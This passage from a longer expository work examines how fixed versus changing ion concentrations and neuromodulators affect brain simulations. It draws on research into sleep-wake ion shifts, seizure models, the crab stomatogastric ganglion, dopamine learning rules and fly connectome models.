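For *Changes in the composition of brain interstitial ions control the sleep-wake cycle* (2016), Ding, O'Donnell and colleagues placed ion-sensitive electrodes in the cortex of mice that fell asleep and woke naturally. On waking, potassium rose by 0.4 mM from about 3.7 mM, calcium fell by 0.13 mM from about 1.36 mM, and magnesium fell by 0.11 mM. The fluid also became less acidic, and the space between cells shrank. Sleep and anaesthesia brought the opposite changes. The rise in potassium shifts the potassium equilibrium potential by nearly 3 mV.

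Such changes could be a by-product of busier neurons, so Ding and colleagues altered the ions directly. When they applied fluid with the waking composition to the cortex of sleeping mice, the electrical activity there shifted towards the waking pattern, although the mice did not fully wake. Fluid with the sleeping composition strengthened the slow waves typical of deep sleep, even in mice that were awake. In a separate test, described by the science news site Labroots, sleeping mice woke up when the researchers infused the waking fluid so that it reached the whole brain. Mice that were awake fell asleep when given the sleeping fluid.

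Ding and colleagues treated slices of cortex with tetrodotoxin, a poison that stops neurons from spiking, and then added a mixture of the neuromodulators that the brain releases during waking. Potassium around the neurons still rose by about 0.4 mM. So neuromodulators apparently can change the ions around neurons without first making the neurons fire, in addition to acting through receptors on the neurons. Monai (2026), in *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery*, cautions that tetrodotoxin does not stop every kind of transmitter release and that nobody has identified which cells the potassium came from.

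Potassium also affects neuromodulators. Monai reviews experiments in mice in which changing potassium locally altered the release of noradrenaline, dopamine and serotonin, and in the cortex also changed the animals' behaviour. If potassium and neuromodulators each raise the other, they form a loop that only a coupled simulation can represent in general. Monai notes that the evidence for this loop comes from separate preparations and that no single experiment has shown all of it.

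This complicates the infusion result, because the infused mice still had their own neuromodulators and the added potassium may have released more of them. A simulation reported in the review *Astrocytes* points to a smaller role for the ions. In that model, switching from sleep to waking required certain calcium-sensitive potassium channels to close, which neuromodulators can make them do. The waking ion levels only lowered the threshold for that switch, but they were enough by themselves to move the model from quiet waking to active waking. For this second step, according to Rasmussen and colleagues, potassium rose by 0.5 mM, calcium fell by 0.15 mM and magnesium fell by 0.1 mM, and the rise in potassium accounted for most of the effect. The word "control" in the 2016 title is therefore stronger than the combined evidence supports.

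Later measurements also show that potassium changes while an animal is awake. It rose by 0.6 to 1 mM across several areas of cortex when mice that had been standing still began to run. The rise began about a second before the movement, so the movement can't have caused it. An increase of that size raised neurons' membrane potential from −70 to −66 mV. When experimenters raised potassium by a similar amount in awake mice, the visual cortex responded more strongly to what the animals saw.

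Independent support is more limited. Ding, O'Donnell and their senior colleague Maiken Nedergaard also co-wrote the 2020 review. In a 1976 experiment on cats, stimulating an arousal centre in the brainstem raised potassium in the visual cortex by 1.5 to 2 mM. In people, Lyckenvik and colleagues found slightly more potassium in spinal fluid taken in the afternoon than in fluid taken earlier in the day. Both findings fit the 2016 results, but neither shows that the ions cause waking.

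Chloride links electrolytes to mental performance. It sets the voltage towards which the inhibitory transmitter GABA pulls a neuron. With 130 mM chloride outside the neuron and 6 mM inside, that voltage is −82 mV, well below the neuron's resting voltage. If the inside level doubled, it would be −64 mV, and GABA would inhibit the neuron much less. *Chloride ions in health and disease* reports that chloride inside certain neurons of the cortex rises during waking and falls during sleep, and that lowering it in sleep-deprived animals was enough to restore their performance. A model with fixed chloride would not reproduce this effect of sleep loss.

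Modellers who hold ion concentrations constant still have to choose the values carefully. Rasmussen and colleagues describe a detailed simulation of a small piece of cortex in which lowering calcium from 1.4 to 1.25 mM switched the network from synchronised bursts to irregular firing. The levels that Ding and colleagues measured, about 1.36 mM in sleep and 1.23 mM in waking, span nearly the same range. An error of 0.1 mM could therefore put a simulated cortex in the wrong state. But lowering calcium made more neurons burst in the spinal cord of newborn mice, so modellers cannot assume that it has the same effect throughout the nervous system.

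### Seizures, spreading depolarisation and low sodium

Neurons release potassium when they fire, and extra potassium makes them and their neighbours fire more readily. Membrane pumps, glial cells and diffusion normally clear it fast enough to limit this feedback. Brushing a cat's paw raised potassium by 0.4 to 0.7 mM in the part of the cortex that senses touch. Rasmussen and colleagues report that it can rise 8 to 12 mM above its usual level in a seizure. The space between cells also shrinks by 30 to 50% during seizure-like activity, so the same amount of released potassium raises the concentration more.

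In spreading depolarisation, neurons lose nearly all their voltage in a wave that moves slowly across the cortex. It can follow a stroke, and many neurologists think it causes the visual disturbances that precede some migraines. Potassium outside the cells can reach 55 to 85 mM. Even if the concentration inside stayed at 140 mM, potassium's equilibrium potential would then be only −25 to −13 mV, far above the voltage at which sodium channels can recover. A model that fixes external potassium at 3 mM can't represent this state, because it maintains the gradient whatever the neurons do.

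Low blood sodium can cause confusion, seizures and coma. Sodium in spinal fluid follows blood sodium moderately, according to Lyckenvik and colleagues, so a fall in the blood can reach the brain. Suppose sodium outside the neuron in the table drops from 144 to 120 mM while potassium stays at 4 mM. The Goldman equation then gives a resting voltage of −71 mV instead of −68 mV, which makes the neuron slightly harder to excite and so can't explain a seizure. Much of the harm comes from water, which moves into cells when the fluid around them becomes too dilute and makes the brain swell. A modeller who changed only the sodium constant would get the wrong symptoms, because the model also needs the cells' volume. The hormones that regulate salt and water would have to come from a model of the body.

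### A neuron model with changing ions

Cressman and colleagues built a model of one neuron in which ion concentrations change with its activity. An ordinary version has four variables: the voltage, two for the state of the ion channels, and the calcium inside the cell. They added two more, the potassium outside and the sodium inside:

change in outside potassium = release by the neuron − return by pumps − uptake by glia − diffusion away

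change in inside sodium = entry into the neuron − removal by pumps

At each moment the program puts the ion concentrations into the Nernst equation and uses the resulting equilibrium potentials to calculate the currents. It calculates the remaining potassium and sodium levels from the other two by simple arithmetic, and keeps chloride fixed.

The simulated neuron is surrounded by a bath of fluid, like a brain slice in a laboratory dish, and it rests when the bath contains the usual 4 mM of potassium. When Cressman and colleagues doubled this to 8 mM, the neuron began to have seizure-like episodes, firing rapidly for tens of seconds with silence in between. Real brain slices also produce such episodes at about 8 mM. During an episode, potassium builds up outside the neuron and sodium builds up inside, until the pumps, glia and diffusion lower the potassium outside and the firing stops.

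Cressman and colleagues also held the same neuron's ion concentrations fixed at many different values, and each time the cell settled into either rest or continued spiking. None of these fixed concentrations produced episodes that start and stop by themselves. They then replaced the individual spikes with average currents, leaving only the two ion variables, and the ion concentrations still rose and fell slowly, much as before. The averaging works because an episode lasts about ten thousand times as long as a spike.

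In this simplified version, the episodes begin abruptly when potassium in the bath reaches about 7.6 mM and end at about 8.6 mM. Above that range, potassium stays high and the full model fires rapidly and continuously. Weaker uptake by glia makes the swings in potassium larger, and in one run it peaked near 40 mM, high enough to silence the neuron briefly through depolarisation block.

The model covers one cell in a bath, whereas a person's seizure involves synapses and large networks. It also assumes that glia never fill up with potassium, and Cressman and colleagues expect substantial errors after thousands of seconds. Other models suggest that the basic mechanism is not specific to this one. *A unified physiological framework of transitions between seizures, sustained ictal activity* reproduces six recorded patterns of activity with four equations, two fast and two slow, by varying a single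 parameter. *The Na+/K+-ATPase generically enables deterministic bursting in class I neurons* shows that the sodium–potassium pump and the build-up of potassium are enough to produce slow bursting in a broad class of neuron models.

The extra computation looks modest. Two more variables for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would add 172 billion numbers to a model that already has roughly 100 trillion synapses. Potassium also spreads between neighbouring cells, so a whole-brain model would have to represent the fluid between them. But a program could update these slowly changing quantities less often than voltages. Finding the right pump rates and glial uptake for each region would probably be harder than the computation.

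### What a fixed ionic background can support

Fixed ion concentrations, set to waking values, are probably adequate for simulating someone who is awake, healthy and doing ordinary things for a few minutes. Recognising a face, answering a question or recalling a holiday should cause only small, local changes in concentration. If the simulated person gets up and runs, the model will miss a rise in potassium with an effect of about 4 mV. A modeller could include that effect in the simulated action of the neuromodulators that accompany arousal, at least where potassium and those neuromodulators reliably rise together.

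Simulating sleep requires at least two sets of electrolyte values, one for sleep and one for waking. Switching between them at fixed times, such as 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., could support a regular night's sleep. For the simulated person to doze off during a dull lecture or wake at a loud noise, the model's own arousal signals would have to trigger the switch.

A simulation with fixed ion concentrations cannot reproduce spreading depolarisation, or seizures whose start and end depend on ions building up and being cleared. Its synapses can still make the network fire excessively, and a modeller might tune that firing to look like a seizure, but the network would respond wrongly to a change in potassium or a failure of the glia. Some people would accept a simulated mind that never had seizures, but their absence is an error in a model of a person with epilepsy or one meant to show the full range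 of human behaviour.

Long mental effort is the least certain case. Monai proposes that hours of demanding thought may strain the brain's ability to regulate its ions, making performance unstable and slow to recover. Monai found no direct test of this idea and no comparable measurements of the ions during ordinary mental work. The effect could also involve working memory, since the brain may hold information in mind partly through persistent network activity. *The influence of sodium and potassium dynamics on excitability, seizures* (2009), a companion paper to the single-neuron study, suggests that glia determine how well this activity withstands disturbance. If Monai is right, a simulated person with fixed ions would make fewer mistakes late in a long exam than a real person would.

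## How neuromodulators change what the same circuit does

Neuromodulators such as dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline act only on cells that have receptors for them. They alter those cells' ion channels and synapses, which can change the pattern of activity a circuit produces without changing its wiring. A modeller who knows only the wiring therefore can't tell which of several patterns the circuit should produce.

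### From release to a changed neuron

Noradrenaline acts on the hippocampus, a region people need to form new memories, through the usual steps of neuromodulation. Neurons in the brainstem release noradrenaline from their axons, and it binds to G-protein-coupled receptors on the surface of hippocampal neurons. These receptors have no ion channel of their own. The receptor activates a G protein on the inside of the membrane, and the G protein switches on an enzyme that makes cyclic AMP. Cyclic AMP is a second messenger, a small molecule that carries the signal onwards inside the cell. It activates another enzyme, which attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. Among other effects, this weakens a potassium current that builds up during a run of spikes and slows the neuron's firing. The same input then makes the neuron fire faster and for longer.

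This chain acts more slowly than a fast synapse, and its effects can last from seconds to hours. All vertebrate dopamine receptors work this way. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the human genome encodes about 800 G-protein-coupled receptors, about half of which serve the senses. In 2008, the molecules that bind to many of the others were still unknown, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite a forecast that biologists would discover about 50 more transmitters as they identified these molecules.

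A model does not have to follow each step of the chain. In a standard neuron model, the voltage *V* changes according to

*C* × d*V*/d*t* = *I* − Σ *G*(i) × *p*(i) × (*V* − *E*(i))

where *C* is the membrane's capacitance, *I* is the input current, and the sum runs over the types of ion channel. For each type, *G*(i) is the conductance with every channel open, *p*(i) is the fraction open at that moment, and *E*(i) is the equilibrium potential. Changes in ion concentration act on *E*(i), whereas neuromodulators act mostly on *G*(i). If *m* is the modulator's effect on a scale from 0 to 1, the simplest rule is

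*G*(i) = *G*₀(i) × (1 + *k*(i) × *m*)

with *k*(i) negative for channels that the modulator closes and zero for those it leaves alone.

A change in one conductance can move the neuron's threshold. Suppose that a neuron has a leak conductance of 10 nanosiemens and fires when its voltage gets 15 millivolts above rest. It needs an input of at least 10 × 15 = 150 picoamperes. If a modulator closes a fifth of the leak channels, 120 picoamperes are enough. With a capacitance of 200 picofarads, an input of 130 picoamperes produces no spikes before the change and about 16 a second after it. (Closing potassium channels would also raise the resting voltage, which this example ignores.)

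The potassium current that noradrenaline weakens affects gain instead. Let the neuron's firing rate *r* rise by *s* for each unit of input above the threshold *θ*, and let firing at rate *r* produce an opposing current *b* × *r*. Then *r* = *s*(*I* − *θ* − *br*), which rearranges to

*r* = *s*/(1 + *sb*) × (*I* − *θ*)

If *sb* = 1, the gain is 0.5*s*. If the modulator removes three quarters of the opposing current, the gain rises by 60%, to 0.8*s*. Reducing an opposing current is one physical basis for the gain *g*(*m*) in the earlier one-neuron model.

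### A small circuit with many rhythms

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of 26 to 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Physiologists mapped its wiring decades ago by recording from its neurons, so they can study how modulators change a circuit they already know well. The ganglion produces a fast, continuous pyloric rhythm, which filters food, and a slower, intermittent gastric mill rhythm, which drives the stomach's teeth.

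The pyloric rhythm starts with a pacemaker neuron called AB, which fires in bursts without any input. Gap junctions connect it to two PD neurons, so the three burst together. They inhibit the other neurons in the circuit, which are the LP neuron and the PY neurons. When the burst ends, LP recovers first and fires, then the PY neurons fire, and then the pacemaker starts the next cycle.

The wiring diagram shows no clear boundary between the circuits for the two rhythms. Many neurons switch from one rhythm to the other, and some pairs of neurons both inhibit each other and share a gap junction, so their connections have opposing effects. The modulators present determine which connections matter. Some synapses are silent under one modulator and strong under another, and a neuron that fires steadily can start to fire in bursts.

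More than 30 substances modulate the ganglion, according to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*. The review *Dopamine* reports that dopamine alone affects every aspect of the pyloric circuit. The table matches the targets listed in that review with what a modeller would change.

| What dopamine alters | Parameter in a model | What the parameter affects |
|---|---|---|
| A-type potassium current | Its conductance | How long a neuron waits to fire after inhibition |
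| Inward current that inhibition switches on, called the H current | Its conductance | How quickly a neuron recovers from inhibition |
| Inward current that calcium switches on | Its conductance | How long a burst lasts |
| Voltage-gated potassium current | Its conductance | The shape and spacing of spikes |
| Synapses | Their strength and how it changes with use | How strongly one neuron inhibits another |
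| The part of the axon where spikes begin | The threshold there | Whether and where a spike starts |

Different modulators produce different activity in the ganglion. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* lists several ways to start the crab's gastric mill rhythm. A tachykinin-related peptide and the pyrokinin peptides produce similar versions of it, while another peptide, proctolin, excites all of the gastric mill's motor neurons. Hormones in the crab's blood can also start the rhythm. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* compared four modulators of the pyloric circuit, including serotonin and proctolin, and found that they differed in which patterns of activity they made more likely.

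Removing neuromodulators also changes a circuit's output. In *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal* (2015), Hamood, Haddad and colleagues cut off the modulatory input that the ganglion receives from other parts of the crab's nervous system. Within 30 minutes, the pyloric rhythm slowed and the relative timing of its neurons shifted, and these changes persisted. Eve Marder concludes in *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012) that the connectome supplies only a minimal structure, from which the modulators present build the working circuit.

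A model may not need 30 separate mechanisms, however. Several of the ganglion's modulators bind to different receptors and use different second messengers but activate the same inward current, which physiologists call the modulator-activated current. One conductance per neuron could represent the sum of those effects. The model would still have to specify which neurons respond to which modulator, because the modulators act on different sets of cells.

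The effects of neuromodulators are harder to measure than to add to a model. Experimenters usually bathe the whole ganglion in one substance. Blitz (2023), in *Neural circuit regulation by identified modulatory projection neurons*, warns that this does not always have the same effect as when neurons release the substance themselves. Neurons often release several transmitters together, and feedback from the circuit controls when they release them. A model that takes every parameter from bath experiments could therefore respond incorrectly to natural release.

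Some circuits release their own modulators. In the sea slug *Tritonia*, some neurons in the swimming circuit release serotonin, which strengthens the synapses of others in the circuit. *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability* cites simulations suggesting that the circuit cannot produce its rhythm without this effect. Because swimming drives serotonin release and serotonin helps sustain swimming, it makes sense to simulate the two together.

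Modulators change vertebrate circuits in similar ways. Around dawn, some cells in the retina release dopamine, which closes gap junctions and shifts the retina from night vision to day vision. The daily cycle and light both control this release. A simulated eye with dopamine fixed at its noon level would stay in day vision even in a dark room.

### Many settings for the same rhythm

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated 20,250,000 versions of a simplified pyloric circuit to find out how precisely a circuit's parameters must be set. The model has three neurons connected by seven synapses. One neuron, the pacemaker, represents AB and the PD neurons together, another represents LP, and the third represents all the PY neurons. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving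 neuron's voltage almost still. They also chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with its own mix of ion channels, and simulated every combination of neurons and synapse strengths.

About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters, whose cycles lasted 1.5 seconds on average. A circuit passed if 15 features, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, all fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. Of all the circuits, 452,516 passed, or 2.2%. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses ranged over every strength tested. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in the animal.

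Circuits could behave very similarly without having similar parameters. Prinz and colleagues picked a medium-speed circuit and found 633 others that differed from it by less than 10% on all 15 features. Within this group, the strengths of most synapses varied over the full range. The choice of pacemaker mattered more because it largely determined the speed of the rhythm.

A modeller who wants to reproduce one behaviour doesn't have to find the particular conductances of one lobster, because hundreds of thousands of other combinations also produce a normal rhythm. But only one in 45 of the combinations tried did so, so values chosen without regard to how they fit together would probably fail.

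Measurements suggest that real animals do differ this much, which a search through models can't show. In an abstract for the *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2018), Marder reports that many of the ganglion's important parameters vary two- to sixfold between animals. The rhythm varies less. Goaillard, Taylor and colleagues (2009), in *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, found that each neuron's bursts came at a consistent point in the cycle from crab to crab. The start of the PY burst varied most, with a standard deviation of only 5% of a cycle.

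Ion channels may need to be modelled more accurately than synapses. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* describes 100 circuits with similar rhythms, built from the 2004 model with the modulator-activated current added. In all 100, random changes to the neurons' own conductances destroyed the rhythm more often than changes of the same relative size to the synapses. The tests on neurons changed 27 conductances and the tests on synapses only seven, which may explain part of the difference. The result is still a problem for models that start from a connectome, which reveals little about ion channels.

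### Alike at baseline, different when modulated

Prinz and colleagues tested their circuits in one condition, without modulators. They point out that fewer circuits might have passed if each had also had to respond correctly to modulation, and later experiments support this.

Morozova, Newstein and colleagues (2022), in *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, built circuits from pairs of living crab neurons. A computer read both neurons' voltages and injected into each the current that an inhibitory synapse from the other would have produced, along with an H current. Neurons connected like this can take turns firing in two ways. In a "release" circuit, the active neuron's activity declines until it stops inhibiting its partner. In an "escape" circuit, the inhibited neuron recovers and shuts off the active one.

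Over a range of settings, the two kinds of circuit had similar rhythms, although bursts filled a smaller part of each cycle in escape circuits. Morozova and colleagues say it is practically impossible to tell from the spikes alone which mechanism is at work. They then used the computer to add the modulator-activated current to both neurons.

| Measurement | Escape, before and after | Release, before and after |
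|---|---|---|
| Cycles per second | 0.236 and 0.237 | 0.289 and 0.220 |
| Spikes per burst | 6.7 and 7.6 | 7.6 and 14.4 |

The same modulation therefore slowed release circuits by about a quarter and nearly doubled their spikes per burst, but barely affected the rhythm of escape circuits. It also restarted release circuits that had stopped when warmed, in all four preparations tested. A model built on the wrong mechanism could match the animal well without a modulator but respond differently when one was added.

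Neurons that fire alike can also differ in how strongly they respond to input. In *Dimensionality reduction of neuronal degeneracy reveals two interfering physiological mechanisms*, Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2024) studied model neurons that fire alike despite having different ion channels. About 40% of the variation came mainly from raising or lowering all the conductances together. This scaling leaves the neuron's own firing pattern intact, but a neuron with higher conductances responds less to a given input because more of the current leaks away.

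The differences can take days to appear. Fyon and Drion (2026), in *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate*, simulated 200 neurons that all fired steadily but had different mixes of channels. When they represented a modulator as a direct change to two conductances, all 200 began to fire in bursts. Real neurons also adjust their channels slowly to keep their internal calcium near a target. When they let this process run in the model, some neurons stopped bursting and others ended up with unrealistic activity.

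Fyon and Drion got reliable results by adding feedback to the modulator's own action. The feedback gradually moves the two conductances towards values that depend on the neuron's other conductances, and the neurons kept bursting while their calcium returned to its target. The simulations show that such feedback would help, but not that neurons have it in this form, since it does not represent any particular second messenger. They also show that a fixed percentage change in a conductance can be right at first but wrong a week later.

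Some evidence suggests that modulators reduce differences between individuals. *Neuromodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Neuronal Output* reports that exciting one identified neuron with modulators made its responses more alike across animals. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* found a similar effect on the whole pyloric circuit when several modulators acted together at moderate concentrations. Living animals usually have such mixtures, so their circuits may differ less from one animal to another than they do in experiments with a single modulator. A modeller should therefore compare the model with the animal under several realistic mixtures as well as at baseline.

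### How dopamine gates learning

Many theories of learning start from the idea that a synapse grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. This rule has two factors, presynaptic and postsynaptic activity. On its own, it would strengthen whatever the animal did, whether or not the action worked. A three-factor rule adds a neuromodulator that carries information about the action's result.

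The result usually comes later than the activity that caused it, so the synapse needs a temporary record. Modellers call this an eligibility trace, *e*:

d*e*/d*t* = −*e*/*τ* + (presynaptic activity × postsynaptic activity)

d*w*/d*t* = *η* × (*D* − *D*₀) × *e*

Joint activity raises the trace, which then fades with time constant *τ*. The synapse's strength, *w*, changes only while the trace remains and dopamine, *D*, differs from its background level, *D*₀. The synapse strengthens when *D* is above *D*₀ and weakens when *D* is below it. The constant *η* sets the speed of learning.

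Suppose that joint activity sets the trace to 1, that *τ* is one second, and that a reward later raises dopamine by one unit for 0.2 seconds. If the rise begins one second after the joint activity, the synapse strengthens by 0.067*η*. If it begins after five seconds, the synapse strengthens about 1/55 as much. Real synapses have a similar time limit. In a 2014 experiment, researchers stimulated individual synapses in slices of mouse striatum, a deep brain region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. Dopamine made the receiving side of a synapse grow only if it arrived 0.3 to 2 seconds after the stimulation.

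Dopamine neurons often fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. A common model sets *D* − *D*₀ in proportion to this difference, the prediction error. Suppose a reward is worth 1, the prediction starts at 0, and each reward moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the reward received. The first reward gives an error of 1. After ten rewards the prediction has risen to 0.65, so the same reward now gives an error of only 0.35 and a proportionally smaller dopamine signal.

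A simulated person might have to choose between two buttons, only one of which gives a reward. If dopamine stays at *D*₀, the synapses governed by this rule never change. If it stays constant at a higher level, every press strengthens the synapses that produced it, whichever button was pressed. Replaying dopamine bursts at the times recorded in an earlier session would reinforce whatever the person was doing when each burst occurred. To learn which button gives the reward, the model has to calculate dopamine from its own predictions and the rewards it receives, which makes it a coupled simulation. A model that held dopamine constant could still learn in ways that don't depend on dopamine.

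Experiments on mice suggest that steady dopamine is enough for some behaviour. Mice that cannot load dopamine into vesicles still move when they receive L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine. In 2024, Pascal Kaeser's laboratory at Harvard removed a protein that dopamine neurons need for rapid release. A background level of dopamine remained, and the mice moved normally. They also learned to tell rewarded cues from unrewarded ones, although they pursued rewards less vigorously. Their rapid signals were greatly weakened but not absent, so the experiment did not fully test whether constant dopamine is enough. Still, mice seem able to learn from rewards either with much weaker dopamine signals than the simple rule would suggest or by other means.

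### How far a modulator travels

In the three-factor rule, *D* is a single number. In the brain, dopamine leaves the axon at many separate sites and spreads by diffusion. A molecule that diffuses in three dimensions covers a typical distance *x* in a time of about

*t* ≈ *x*²/6*D*

where *D* now stands for the diffusion coefficient. For dopamine in brain tissue this is about 300 square micrometres per second, roughly 40% of its value in water.

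| Distance | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| 1 micrometre | 0.0006 seconds |
| 10 micrometres | 0.06 seconds |
| 100 micrometres | 6 seconds |
| 1 millimetre | 9 minutes |

The time grows with the square of the distance, so diffusion is quick between neighbouring cells and very slow across a brain region.

Uptake limits the spread further. Transporters carry dopamine back into cells, and if they remove a constant fraction *k* per second, then around a steadily releasing site the concentration falls in proportion to

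e^(−*x*/*L*)/*x*, with *L* = √(*D*/*k*)

If uptake accounts for all of the 100-millisecond half-life that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, *k* is about 7 per second and *L* is about 7 micrometres. At 20 micrometres, uptake leaves only about 5% of what diffusion alone would deliver. Hardly any dopamine could travel a millimetre, since diffusing that far takes nine minutes, or more than 5,000 half-lives. Dopamine reaches large areas because the axons that release it branch widely. How far it diffuses also depends on the region. The prefrontal cortex has fewer dopamine transporters than the striatum, and uptake ten times slower would raise *L* to about 21 micrometres.

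Researchers are still studying how precisely dopamine neurons use this short range. Most dopamine receptors and transporters lie outside synapses, which fits the older view that dopamine spreads through the surrounding fluid. Yee, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete spatiotemporal encoding of striatal dopamine transmission*, examined dopamine's effects within individual neurons of the striatum. A university statement about this work, CU Anschutz's *New discovery reveals dopamine operates with surgical precision*, describes more localised signals that reach particular branches of a neuron at particular moments.

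Dopamine signals also differ between regions. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, recorded from dopamine neurons that project to different parts of the striatum and found that they carry distinct signals. Their computer model suggests that these differences suit the role of each part and let the neurons represent a wider range of values. A simulation with a single dopamine level for the whole brain would average those signals.

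### One number, a regional map or a fine grid

A single global number can represent a modulator whose level rises and falls across the whole brain at once. Noradrenaline's role in waking up is a plausible example. Neurons can still respond differently to the same number, because each has its own receptors and its own values of *k*(i).

When regions receive different neuromodulator signals, the model must track levels by location. It could divide the brain into blocks one millimetre wide and give each its own level, which rises as axons inside the block release the neuromodulator and falls with uptake. For dopamine, the model could ignore diffusion between blocks, because so little dopamine travels that far.

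A fine grid is necessary only if behaviour depends on differences over a few micrometres. With the simplest method of calculating diffusion, the time step can't exceed *h*²/(6*D*), where *h* is the width of a compartment and *D* is the diffusion coefficient. Making the compartments ten times narrower therefore requires 1,000 times as many compartments and 100 times as many steps, or 100,000 times as much computation. The estimates below assume a brain of 1.4 litres, 200 modulators, four bytes for each number and dopamine's diffusion coefficient. They also assume that the whole volume is a uniform medium and that the global number and the regional map are updated 100 times a second.

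| Representation | Levels per modulator | Memory for 200 modulators | Updates per simulated second, for one modulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global number | 1 | 800 bytes | 100 |
| Blocks of 1 millimetre | 1.4 million | 1.1 gigabytes | 140 million |
| Grid of 10 micrometres | 1.4 trillion | 1.1 petabytes | 25 trillion |
| Grid of 1 micrometre | 1,400 trillion | 1.1 exabytes | 2.5 million trillion |

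A regional map would add almost nothing to the computing needs of a model with 100 trillion synapses. For comparison, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a 10-micrometre grid of the brain's electric fields would take about 10 terabytes, which they considered manageable. A grid that coarse would blur the dopamine from a single release site, because its compartments are wider than *L*. A one-micrometre grid would show that detail, but simulating one modulator in real time would take about 25 supercomputers, each performing a million trillion operations a second, assuming about ten arithmetic operations per update.

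The model could use the finest grid only where necessary. The human striatum is about 20 cubic centimetres, so a one-micrometre grid for dopamine there would need about 80 terabytes and roughly a third of one such supercomputer. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest estimating how far each of the roughly 200 known signalling molecules spreads, to find out which ones need a spatial model. Nitric oxide, which spreads fast and far, needs only a coarse grid.

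Very local signals may not need a grid either. If dopamine from one release site reaches only a few nearby branches, the program can list those branches and treat the site as a slow synapse onto each of them. The amount of computation would then depend on the number of release sites and their targets, and empty space would require none. A detailed scan could show which branches are close enough, but it would also have to identify their receptors.

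A regional map may well be enough for learning from rewards. The eligibility trace already marks the synapses that were recently active, so a dopamine signal that reaches a whole region still changes only those synapses. Branch-level signals could make the learning more precise, but nobody has shown how much an animal's behaviour would change without them. Modellers could test this by training the same simulated striatum with each kind of signal. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still largely leave out neuromodulation, so most are not ready for this comparison.

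## What simulations of worm and fly brains reproduce with little chemistry

Several groups have built running models from the wiring of a fly or a worm, with almost no chemistry, and compared them with living animals. These comparisons are the closest we have to a direct test of what a model can do without modulators, hormones or changing ion levels. The fly models do well on taste, grooming and a few reflexes. In the worm, a model based on the wiring poorly predicts how signals spread between neurons in experiments.

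### Feeding and grooming in a fly's brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the brain of an adult fly. Every neuron has the same properties and follows two equations:

d*V*/d*t* = (*V*₀ − *V* + *u*) / (20 ms)

d*u*/d*t* = −*u* / (5 ms)

*V* is the neuron's voltage, *V*₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), and *u* is the input from its synapses, which fades within milliseconds. When *V* reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires. Its spike changes *u* in each neuron it contacts by 0.275 mV times the number of synapses between them. The change is positive if the sending neuron's predicted transmitter excites and negative if it inhibits, and the model includes no other chemistry. By these equations, a single spike must arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire,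 so neurons usually need several inputs close together in time.

Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the 0.275 mV. According to Minnick and colleagues, it was set so that sugar would activate MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube). The sugar response is therefore weak evidence for the model, although it depends on the wiring. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in one simulation out of 100, compared with every simulation that used the real strengths.

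The predictions that the researchers checked in living flies are better evidence. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 did. It had predicted no effect for the other 95, but four of them lifted it. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but predicting no effect every time would have been right for 87%, because most types do nothing. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% were right, or 84% if this screen is excluded.

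Some of the correct predictions were unexpected. Physiologists had linked Ir94e taste neurons to the fly's attraction to low salt, but in the model these neurons inhibited MN9. When Shiu and colleagues activated them in flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar. The response to strong sugar persisted, as it had in the model. Grooming was a more independent test, because nobody had adjusted the model for it. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antenna connect to a neuron that triggers grooming, one group through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Only the first group activated that neuron strongly in the model, and recordings from flies showed the same difference.

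The failures mostly involved two kinds of neuron. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so activating an inhibitory neuron by itself has no effect. In a living brain, many neurons are already active, and inhibition can quieten them. This is why the model missed the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which is probably inhibitory. Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, perhaps by silencing another inhibitory neuron.

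The other kind releases modulators. Silencing a cell type called Usnea makes real flies less responsive to sugar, but it had no such effect in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides. They reduced only Usnea cells' supply of an enzyme that flies need to make neuropeptides, and the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. They expect the model to do poorly on any circuit with extensive neuromodulation or signalling outside synapses.

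A modeller can partly fix the silent baseline by adding another constant, the average rate of background input. Minnick and colleagues used the same neuron equations to simulate a fly's brain and nerve cord together. In one test, they gave every neuron random background input averaging 2 spikes per second. A pair of steering neurons then reduced the drive to the legs on their own side, as they do in living flies, although the effect fell just short of the study's preset threshold. But the same background input weakened MN9's response to sugar so much that it no longer passed its own test, so one level of input did not suit both circuits.

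### Motion vision with fitted constants

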